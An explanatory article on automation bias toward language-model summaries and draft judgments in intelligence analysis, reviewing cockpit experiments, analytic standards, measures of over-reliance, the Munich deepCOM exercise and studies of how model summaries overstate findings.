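# Automation bias toward language-model summaries and assessments in intelligence analysis

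## What automation bias is and how acceptance of wrong machine text is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit computers. It is now also a concern for intelligence analysts, who read reports about foreign events and tell policymakers what they mean. Some of what analysts read now comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce fluent text on request, and can condense forty reports into a page, pull out the passages that bear on a question, or draft an answer. Some of what they write is wrong. It is hard to say how often analysts accept the errors, partly because few experiments have used analysts and partly because researchers have counted acceptance in different ways.

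### Origin in the cockpit

By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in an airline-style "glass cockpit" where the automation created opportunities for error. They explained such errors by proposing that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people treat the cue as a reason to stop looking. This leads to omission errors, in which people miss something because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they act on or repeat something wrong that the machine supplied.

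*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They held a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, staying silent on six and giving a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did, so they could get the right answer by glancing at the gauges and map.

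Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events without the aid and 2.44 with it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94%, but this general doubt evidently did little to make them check it when it failed. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

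Skitka then tested remedies that an office might try, using 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify everything. Only explaining the two error types helped. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not change omission errors.

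Skitka's participants were undergraduates pressing buttons for course credit, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to professional analysts. More importantly, the students could check the aid against an instrument that was always right. An analyst who doubts a sentence in a machine's summary has to check it against the source report, which may itself be mistaken or deliberately false.

### What an analyst does

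Martin's *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses, and the work of interpretation, to a service that can reach what they cannot. In an invented example, a policymaker asks whether a certain country will test a long-range missile in the next three months. The analyst collects three reports: a human source heard from a cousin at the test range that fuel had arrived, an intercepted call mentioned cancelled leave for technicians, and a satellite photograph showed a covered launch pad. None of these settles the question, so the analyst weighs them, considers other explanations, such as an inspection or a bluff, and writes a judgment.

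That judgment has two qualifiers that outsiders often confuse. Probability is how likely the test is, and confidence is how good the basis for the estimate is. An analyst can think a test likely but have low confidence in that view because so much of it depends on the cousin.

In the United States, the written standard for this work is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts to be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, to draw on all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft" standards. Four are directly relevant to machine-written text: analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, distinguish underlying intelligence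 from their own assumptions and conclusions, and assess plausible alternatives. The other five concern relevance to the customer, clear argument, consistency with earlier judgments, accuracy, and the use of visual material.

For probability the directive fixes both the words and the numbers behind them:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
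| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers would confuse them.

Directive 203 contains nothing about AI, and its standards assume an author who knows which words came from a source and which from inference. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff poses an open research question: how could anyone verify that a model's intelligence summaries meet the directive, when the same input can yield different outputs and the model may invent its sources? The staff notes that a human analyst who behaved like that would not be trusted. It still expects language models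 to become essential to analysts who work across all sources, because quick summaries of everything the agencies know on a topic are too useful to ignore.

### Where model text enters

Model text can enter the missile case at three points. One is a summary that the analyst reads before the reporting, or instead of it. If the summary turns "heard from a cousin that fuel had arrived" into "fuel has arrived", an analyst who repeats the line makes a commission error. If the summary leaves out the intercepted call and the analyst never learns of it, that is an omission error, which is harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

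A source extract is a passage that the system retrieves or copies from a document and shows as support for its answer. Systems that do this usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Here, acceptance means treating a claim as supported because a passage appears beside it, whether or not the passage supports it.

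A draft judgment is an assessment, probability or recommendation written by a model, such as "A test in the next three months is likely." Writing these judgments comes closest to the analyst's own job. An analyst can accept one by signing off on it unchanged, or only by shifting their own estimate towards it.

The CIA has said it intends to use model text at this last point too. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part a busy reader reads. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That may be hard to ensure, because choosing the wording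 of a key judgment is a good part of the thinking. If the same software also checks the draft against the standards, the analyst will be reviewing a machine-written draft that the software has already rated as sound.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. It is unclear how much a person contributed to that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written "without human involvement", but this is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from Ellis. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". None of these accounts gives the report's subject or indicates whether anyone reviewed it before it went out. Even if AI wrote the whole report,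 people may still have read it, and automation bias concerns how readers treat such text.

The CIA is in a hurry to adopt AI. Semafor quotes Ellis as expecting AI co-workers in all the analytic platforms within two years. In DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, argues that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that by September Ellis was saying officers were already getting advanced models. Policymakers may also start to read model text directly. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* cites OSIRIS, a CIA platform, as evidence that officials are starting to interact with intelligence through AI tools and no longer only through finished products. Anyone who queries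 such a tool takes on some of the checking that an analyst would otherwise do.

Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, another 2026 essay in *Studies in Intelligence*, that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate error. If that is right, agencies cannot rely on visible mistakes to warn them. A panel at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group, named automation bias as a significant concern. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, people tend to trust a model's confident output even where an adversary may have poisoned it. These are informed warnings, but neither source gives rates. Training was the only thing that had any effect on Skitka's students, yet *Understanding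 AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for analysts that has not been peer reviewed, holds that most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

### How to measure acceptance

Nobody can score the acceptance of errors without knowing which outputs are wrong. In live intelligence work that knowledge may take months to arrive, or never arrive. Experimenters therefore put false statements into the machine's text themselves (seeded errors), or set questions whose answers they already hold. The basic measure is then the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong machine outputs that a person accepts:

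over-reliance rate = P(accept | machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that", and correct outputs do not affect the probability. Suppose a model's summary contains 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false, and two analysts accept or reject each one. Analyst A accepts 86 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones. Analyst B accepts all 100.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 90) | 86 | 90 |
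| False claims accepted (of 10) | 4 | 10 |
| Right decisions in all (of 100) | 92 | 90 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 100% |

Analyst A judges 92 of the 100 claims correctly, accepting 86 true ones and rejecting 6 false ones. Analyst B accepts every claim without checking and is right 90 times. Their accuracy differs by only two points, although A catches most of the errors and B catches none. True claims outnumber false ones nine to one, so overall accuracy mostly reflects how often the machine was right.

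The ranking can reverse if the model improves. If only 2 claims in 100 are false and both analysts keep their habits, B, who accepts everything, scores 98, while A, who still wrongly rejects about one true claim in twenty, scores about 95. Accepting everything gives the better total when fewer than roughly 7 claims in 100 are false, and a manager who tracks accuracy alone would hold B up as the example. If an adversary then gets false material into the model's sources, so that 30 claims in 100 are false, A falls to about 85 and B to 70. The example assumes that over-reliance rates stay at 40% for A and 100% for B throughout, though real people may grow more careful as they see more errors, or less careful as they see fewer. But it shows why a good accuracy score earned with a good model gives little assurance about how an analyst will perform when the model makes more errors.

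Skitka's first experiment shows the same pattern in real data. Students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses to the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the aid had been wrong on about one event in five and the students had behaved the same way, the overall benefit would have disappeared.

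An analyst who rejects every claim has an over-reliance rate of zero but is right only 10 times in 100, so a low rate does not prove good judgment either. The rate needs to be read alongside the share of correct outputs that the person rejects, which for Analyst A is 4 in 90. With only ten seeded errors, one extra acceptance moves a person's over-reliance rate by ten points, so a comparison between groups needs many participants or many errors to be reliable.

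Another difficulty is that people make mistakes without machines. If a report is confusing, an analyst may misread it with no help from a summary. To isolate the machine's share, an experiment needs a group that does the same task unaided:

effect of the aid = P(error | wrong aid) − P(error | no aid)

Suppose that other analysts, working from the same documents with no machine text, get three of the ten disputed points wrong. Analyst A's 40% then exceeds their rate by only 10 points, and Analyst B's 100% exceeds it by 70. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events and students without it missed 3%, so the aid raised the rate of omission errors by about 38 points. She gives no such comparison for commission errors, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. Machine-written text raises the same problem, since an analyst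 working alone is unlikely to invent the same false detail as a model. A fair baseline therefore requires a question that analysts can answer with or without the machine text, such as whether the reporting shows that fuel has arrived.

Experimenters also choose what counts as accepting a false claim. Participants may click "agree", repeat the claim in their own answer, or leave it in a text they were supposed to edit. In the last case, they may never have reached the sentence. Deference, which means choosing whichever option the machine recommends, is an even looser measure because it includes cases in which the machine was right. A high deference rate may reflect sensible behaviour when the model is very accurate, and researchers can calculate an over-reliance rate only after separating out the wrong recommendations.

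Many of an analyst's outputs are probabilities, which people can accept in part. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the analyst in the missile case puts the chance of a test at 30%, reads a model's draft that gives 70%, and settles on 55%, the estimate has moved 25 of a possible 40 points. The weight of advice is therefore 25/40, or 0.625. A value of 0 means the analyst ignored the draft, and 1 means the analyst fully adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. In Directive 203's terms, the analyst's estimate moved from "unlikely" to the boundary between "roughly even chance" and "likely". A policymaker would read the final estimate as a different message, though the analyst never fully accepted the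 model's number.

The measure doesn't account for the quality of the advice. Moving 0.625 of the way towards 70% is sound practice if that figure is well founded, but it is the failure researchers are trying to detect if the figure comes from planted reports. An experiment therefore has to vary the quality of the advice and compare the weights. The measure also omits changes in confidence. An analyst might stay at 30% but go from low to high confidence because a summary makes one cousin's story look like three independent reports, and the weight of advice would be zero.

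Its most awkward requirement is that the analyst record an initial estimate before seeing the model's draft. If a tool drafts key judgments at the outset, the analyst may have no earlier estimate to record. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning analysts to drafts that differ only in the probability, 70% for some and 20% for others, and comparing the two groups' final estimates. An agency could do the same with its own staff, but it would have to deliberately give some of them a worse draft.

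## Experiments with intelligence analysts and intelligence-style casework

Few researchers have given a language model to people doing intelligence work and scored the results. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave soldiers in Munich half an hour to work with fifty news articles. They wanted to know whether AI tools improve analysis, and did not set out to measure how often people accept a tool's mistakes. But the tool gave wrong answers to two questions that the researchers could mark, and a second group did the same work without it. This provides most of what is needed to calculate an over-reliance rate, which the article does not report.

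### The Khan Shaykhun exercise

The participants were active-duty soldiers between 20 and 33 years old who were studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security at the German military's University of the Bundeswehr Munich. Thirty took part, and the researchers excluded one for technical reasons. Random assignment had given 14 of the remaining 29 the AI tool, while the other 15 worked without it. Nitzl and colleagues had no civilian group, so they could not compare the soldiers with the general public, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did with cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

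The soldiers had to brief a military commander on a real case as it stood on 7 April 2017. On 4 April sarin, a nerve gas, had killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town that the government's opponents held. Nobody disputed that poison gas had been released, but governments disagreed about how. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had bombed a rebel gas store or factory with conventional weapons. The United States then fired cruise missiles at the Al Shayrat airfield.

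They worked from 50 news articles, some from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites. About a third covered the attack directly, a third mentioned it in passing (in stock-market news, for example) and a third were unrelated. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a simple word search could not pick out the relevant ones. The collection mixed *The New York Times* with Russian and Iranian state news agencies and included an item from *Der Postillon*, a German satirical site. Real reporting is similarly messy, though an analyst would also have secret sources.

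The AI tool, deepCOM, had a search that answered questions asked in ordinary language and showed supporting passages from the articles. It also summarised each paragraph in a sentence and tagged people, places, organisations and times. The other group used the same browser interface with a keyword search instead of the AI search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries, and no tags.

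The German AI company Aleph Alpha built deepCOM, and one of the article's four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, lists the company as his affiliation. The conflict-of-interest statement declares no commercial or financial relationship that could be a conflict. This is no reason to doubt the scores, but readers should know that a supplier helped evaluate its own product, especially since the article reports the gains in far more detail than the errors.

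The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, or about 71 seconds per question, and had to cite at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge 19 propositions on NATO's five-step probability scale, which runs from "highly unlikely" (under 10%) to "highly likely" (over 90%), and to state their confidence as high, medium or low.

Seven experienced military analysts, with an average of 21.5 years' service, provided the answer key. They did the exercise without the AI functions or a time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. A high score therefore means agreement with their answers. Nitzl and colleagues concede that soldiers with the tool may have outperformed the experts in places, which the scores would not show.

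### Where the tool helped

The group with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the group without it. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference.

| Questions about | With AI | Without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, time and who held the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release; substances | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
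| Casualties and damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | under 0.001 |
| Whom Germany, the US and Russia blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| How the gas escaped, on each side's account | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| Target, participants and weapons of the US strike | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| German, Syrian and Russian reactions | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
| All 21 questions | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with questions that have a direct, factual answer, and that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. The data support the claim about factual questions better than the claim about ambiguity. On how the gas escaped, an argumentative topic, the AI group's average was 71% higher than the other group's, compared with 45% higher on place, time and control. The statistical evidence for the 71% gap is weak because individual scores varied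 so much. Groups of 14 and 15 give a good chance of detecting only gaps of at least about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), and this gap was less than half of one.

Time also complicates the results, because both groups solved fewer questions towards the end as the clock ran out, and two of the three argumentative blocks came late. The other, on evidence for and against a gas release, was the second block and showed the smallest gain in the table. So the idea that the tool did little for ambiguous questions rests mostly on the three questions in that block. It may still be true, since the AI search supplied only passages and sentences, and weighing conflicting reports takes more than that.

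On the 19 propositions, the soldiers with the tool came closer to the experts' probabilities. Their average distance was 0.85, against 1.04 for the others, in units of each item's standard deviation (p = 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05). For example, almost all the experts judged it "highly unlikely" that the gas was anything other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the other group's average was "unlikely". Some propositions concerned the future, such as whether Russia would keep expanding its air defences in Syria. The researchers scored these against the experts' opinions too, rather than against what later happened.

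Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the groups, despite the better answers. Participants as a whole gave lower confidence ratings than the experts (2.02 against 2.38 on the three-point scale). The researchers suggest that the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything. If so, the tool did not make them forget how little they had read, which is a good sign. But the soldiers rated their confidence only for the propositions, not for the 21 questions, where the researchers knew of specific wrong answers from the AI search. A soldier who copied one of those answers may have felt quite sure of it.

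### Two questions with nothing to find

The researchers included two questions with a false premise among the 21, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations took part in the US air strike, and the correct answer was "none". The other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the correct answer was "nothing", since all sides accepted that gas had escaped.

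Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always gives the most probable answer and always finds some passage that could fit the question. They do not print the wrong answers, but a search for countries connected with the strike could, for example, have returned an article in the collection about Israeli leaders praising it. An analyst who then listed Israel as a participant would have made a commission error, and the passage beside the answer would have made the claim look sourced.

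The article does not report what the soldiers wrote in reply to these two questions, but the scores for individual questions give a partial clue. The AI group did better than the other group on every question except Item 19. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, prints the full list of questions. Counted in order, the trick questions are Items 5 and 17, and Item 19 asks how Germany reacted to the US air strike. The AI group therefore did better on both questions where the AI search is known to have failed. With 21 questions and such small groups, its lower score on Item 19 could easily be chance.

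On both trick questions, the soldiers with a misleading AI search tool still scored higher on average than the soldiers without it. Some soldiers with the tool may have recognized that its answers were wrong, but others may never have put these questions to it or may have found the right answer in the articles first. The air-strike question came late, so more of the soldiers without the tool may have run out of time.

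A group can also score higher on average while relying far too heavily on the tool. Suppose that on the air-strike question 6 of the 14 soldiers with the tool correctly wrote "none" and the other 8 copied a false answer from it, while 4 of the 15 without the tool wrote "none" and the other 11 left the space blank. The AI group would then score 43% and the other group 27%, although more than half of the AI group had repeated an error. These numbers are invented, but the published scores are consistent with them. A marking scheme that gives points only for correct answers scores a blank and a false answer equally. A commander would much prefer the blank, because a false statement that a third country had joined the strike could affect the decision.

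The rules of the exercise may have made copying more likely, because each answer needed a source. There was no obvious article to cite for "none," but the AI search attached a passage to its wrong answer. Analysts face some of the same pressure at work, since a finding with a reference looks more complete than a report that the search found nothing.

Calculating the missing rate would require knowing, for each trick question, how many soldiers asked the AI search, how many of them repeated its answer, and how many soldiers in the other group made the same mistake unaided. The study's datasets are in the journal's supplementary material, and if they include the written answers, another researcher could count these. The result would still be rough. If 7 of the 14 soldiers had repeated the wrong answer to one question, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

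### Errors that the soldiers noticed

Three soldiers in the study had planned to use the tags to pick out relevant articles but gave up because the tags were sometimes wrong, for instance marking people as places. A reader can see that kind of mistake at a glance. Finding out whether another country joined an air strike means opening several articles, and a wrong answer looks no different from a correct one. The soldiers' reaction to the tags is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a false sentence.

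Afterwards, the soldiers with the tool rated its functions from 1 to 5, giving the tags 3.1, the AI search 3.4 and the summaries 4.2. The tags scored low for several reasons, including that the summaries already did much the same job. But Nitzl and colleagues did not test the summaries alone, and they acknowledge that their results apply only to the three functions together.

An example in the paper shows what the summaries could leave out. The source sentence reports that an as yet unidentified gas escaped at about seven on Tuesday morning in an air strike on the small rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun in north-western Syria. The summary is "An air strike on Khan Cheikhoun released an unidentified gas." It omits the time, the region and who held the town, and the first three questions of the exercise asked for these details. The AI group still did well on those questions, so they must have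 found the details elsewhere, perhaps through the search or in the full articles.

The wording also changes slightly, from gas escaping during an air strike in the German original to the strike itself releasing the gas in the German summary. Both sides' accounts involved an air strike, so the change does not show which is right. But the dispute was about how the gas escaped, and a reader who saw only summaries would get a slightly altered version of the evidence on that point.

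Nitzl and colleagues made deepCOM summarise mainly by cutting parts of sentences because, when the model paraphrased, it tended to add things from its training data that were not in the article. Cutting reduced these additions but lost detail. It therefore lowers the risk of commission errors from automation bias but raises the risk of omission errors, which this experiment could not detect.

The experiment shows that a tool with known faults can still leave time-pressed beginners better off on average. It cannot show that the tool saves time, because the groups with and without it both finished in 30 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues instead compare the AI group's time with the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes. They expect experienced analysts to value the tools even more than the students did. That may be right, but an analyst who knows the region may also have less need for a summary and a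 better chance of spotting a false one.

### Shift handovers and an evidence checker

An older American project, which ran from 2020 to 2023, set out to study, among other things, the acceptance of errors in shift handovers, when one analyst passes an unfinished problem to the next. According to the University of Maryland's *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks*, the researchers wanted to know whether chatbot-style assistants would ease or worsen problems such as "inaccuracy blindness", and how people could deal with inaccuracies in the AI itself.

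Handovers deserve attention because they can hide where a claim came from. If a night analyst copies "fuel has arrived" from a model's summary into the handover notes, the morning analyst receives the claim from a trusted colleague. If the claim is wrong, even a morning analyst who is wary of AI may repeat it.

*Developing HATIT* (Paletz, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that came out of the project. The researchers interviewed intelligence professionals and built a handover exercise set in a fictional world, with 59 documents totalling hundreds of pages. Some participants had an assistant called Illuminate, which summarised documents in a conversational style and grouped social media posts by topic, while the others had no AI. This work took place before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so Illuminate was simple by current standards, and few participants can have had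 much practice with such assistants.

The participants with Illuminate had a more accurate "transactive memory" (knowledge of who on the team knows what), but they also reported more frustration and time pressure. The abstract does not report whether anyone repeated an error Illuminate made. Added time pressure might make people check less, but that is a guess. Paletz also wanted a task "simple enough to be used by research participants with minimal training" (quoted in a University of Maryland announcement), so the design did not depend on recruiting analysts.

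A later American programme changes when the machine contributes. In 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a system to help analysts improve their draft reports. IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned technology to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. While the analyst writes, it would point out relevant evidence the analyst had not considered, including contrary evidence, and strengths and weaknesses in the argument. IARPA says the technology is not meant to write complete reports.

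Under this arrangement, the analyst commits to a view before receiving the machine's comments. Researchers could compare the draft before and after each suggestion, using the earlier version as the initial estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice.

An evidence checker can still mislead. An analyst may add an irrelevant or false document because the checker suggested it. The analyst may also assume that a weak inference is sound because the checker did not flag it. Students in Skitka's experiment made a similar error when they missed events that the automated aid failed to announce.

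IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the systems help analysts discover valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning and write better reports. These criteria are sensible, but they all measure benefit, and a trial could meet them without showing analysts a bad suggestion. To learn about automation bias, the testers would also need to deliberately include some wrong suggestions.

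### What 74 studies left untested

Similar gaps appear in published work on open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially available information. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and sorted the main ones by the stage of work they addressed. Fourteen dealt mainly with collecting information and twelve with analysing it, but only four with decision support and four with human review. The reviewers were particularly interested in agentic systems, in which a model chooses its own tools and works through several steps by itself, and concluded that human oversight has been "empirically validated in zero agentic papers".

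The figure applies to their collection of papers, which they assembled partly by expert selection, and they warn that another team using the same search terms might gather a somewhat different set. Such an experiment could therefore exist outside the collection. Still, it is striking that a collection of this size contains no test of human oversight, which people usually offer as the safeguard for these systems.

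Many of the existing evaluations score the model by itself. In one, 25 models and 30 human experts took a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. GPT-4o scored 91.25%, and the experts averaged 72.24%. Another evaluation followed the real workflow of analysts who track hackers, from sorting incoming material through deeper searches to drafting a report. No model described complicated threat actors or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

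The two results have opposite implications for how far to trust a model. An expert who always deferred to the best model would have scored about 19 points higher on the multiple-choice test, but might sign a poor report after doing the same at work. Neither evaluation tested experts working with a model, so neither shows whether experts learn to defer in one setting and defer less in the other.

A study by Palmieri and colleagues comes closer to measuring acceptance. They reported that ten threat hunters, security specialists who look for intruders in computer networks, judged fabricated threat reports to be true about as often as genuine ones. GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, wrote the fakes. The participants were judging whether reports were authentic and had no assistant to rely on, so the experiment measures credulity towards machine-written text more than automation bias. Ten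 people are also too few to estimate a general rate.

Little is known even about how often such systems are wrong. More than twenty of the 74 studies list hallucination, false content produced by a model, as a concern, but only one measured its rate from start to finish in a system built for open-source intelligence. The rate was 4%, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and not reproducible. If that meant four false claims in every hundred, the imaginary Analyst B, who accepts everything, would still score higher on accuracy than Analyst A.

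Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models support collection and sorting while analysts keep responsibility for verification, reporting and decision support. They call this the most defensible arrangement on the current evidence. The proposal is cautious and gives models a smaller role than the CIA plans to. But it relies on analysts to catch the models' errors, and in their table Palmieri and colleagues rate human review as the stage with the least coverage relative to its importance.

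## Errors in summaries and how often readers take them over

If models collect and sort material while analysts verify it, the analysts have to notice errors in the model's summaries. The Munich exercise did not test whether people notice such errors. Three other experiments come closer, though their participants were not analysts. In one, students had the source open beside the summary. In another, online volunteers had seen the source a day or two earlier. In the third, people judging products never saw the source.

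### How a summary goes wrong

A model can add something that the source does not contain. According to Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé*, in December 2024 iPhone owners read an Apple Intelligence summary, under the BBC's name, that falsely announced the suicide of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* recalls a police report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any supervisor would catch the error in the police report, but nothing in the wording of the Mangione alert could have warned a reader that it was false.

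A model can also leave out a fact, or keep a claim but drop the words that limit it. In an example from Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries "Exaggerate Findings," Study Warns* (2025), a model changed the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" to a claim that it was an "effective and safe treatment". A drug can beat a placebo and still have serious side effects, so the new wording goes well beyond the finding.

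Intelligence reports depend heavily on qualifiers. Suppose one reads: "A single source of unknown reliability reports that two brigades have orders to move to the border by Friday. Commanders may cancel the move if the rain continues." Here are three faulty summaries.

| Summary | What went wrong | Error if the analyst relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| A single source of unknown reliability reports that two brigades have orders to move by Friday unless rain continues. Satellite images confirm this. | Invented fact | Commission |
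| A single source of unknown reliability reports that two brigades have orders to move to the border by Friday. | Dropped fact | Omission |
| Two brigades have orders to move to the border by Friday, though commanders may cancel if the rain continues. | Lost qualifier | Commission |

In the last row the model has only deleted words, as when the cousin's story became "fuel has arrived", but this can change a judgment considerably. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack within a month at 50% if the orders are real and 10% if they are not. After reading the original, the analyst gives the source an even chance of being right, and the estimate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, which is "unlikely" in Directive 203's terms. After reading the summary, which states the orders as fact, the analyst takes them as real and, with equally sound reasoning, arrives at 50%, a "roughly even chance".

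### How often qualifiers disappear

Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, and Benjamin Chin-Yee, of Western University's medical faculty, measured this kind of loss in science writing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, they compared 4,900 model summaries with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They first tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2, which were in wide use in January 2024. In March 2025 they tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

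The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They treated the past tense as more limited because "patients improved" describes the people in one trial, while "patients improve" covers patients in general. They then subtracted the number of original texts with a generalised conclusion from the number of summaries with one.

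The medical abstracts give the clearest results because only 20 of the 100 originals contained a generalised conclusion. Of the other 100 abstracts, 88 already contained one, so there were few in which the models could introduce one. The table gives the excess for medical abstracts, in percentage points, for six models that received all three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
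|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's headline range of 26 to 73% comes from the first three rows. Every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstated more when asked for accuracy than when given a plain request. An office that wrote "do not introduce any inaccuracies" into its standard instructions might therefore have increased overstatement while believing it had dealt with the problem. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. The chatbot websites that Peters and Chin-Yee used do not offer that control.

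The paper's figure of 39 for LLaMA 3.3 is the odds that its summaries generalise divided by the odds that the abstracts do, where the odds are the cases that generalise divided by the cases that do not. The difference in shares is smaller: with the plain request, 89 of its 100 medical summaries generalised, compared with 20 of the originals, or about four and a half times as many. The scoring was also strict. A summary that turned "reduced" into "reduces" counted as generalising, though a doctor might not act any differently after reading it. The rates measure how often models broadened a claim, and only some of those changes would mislead anybody.

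Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions, while the model summaries had nearly five times the experts' odds of containing one. So summarising a text does not require overstating it.

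All these models are now old. In the study, newer models generally did worse than older ones, but there were exceptions. On the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 exceeded the original medical abstracts by 21 points, compared with 45 for the older ChatGPT-4o. These results are a poor basis for guessing whether a 2026 model would do better or worse.

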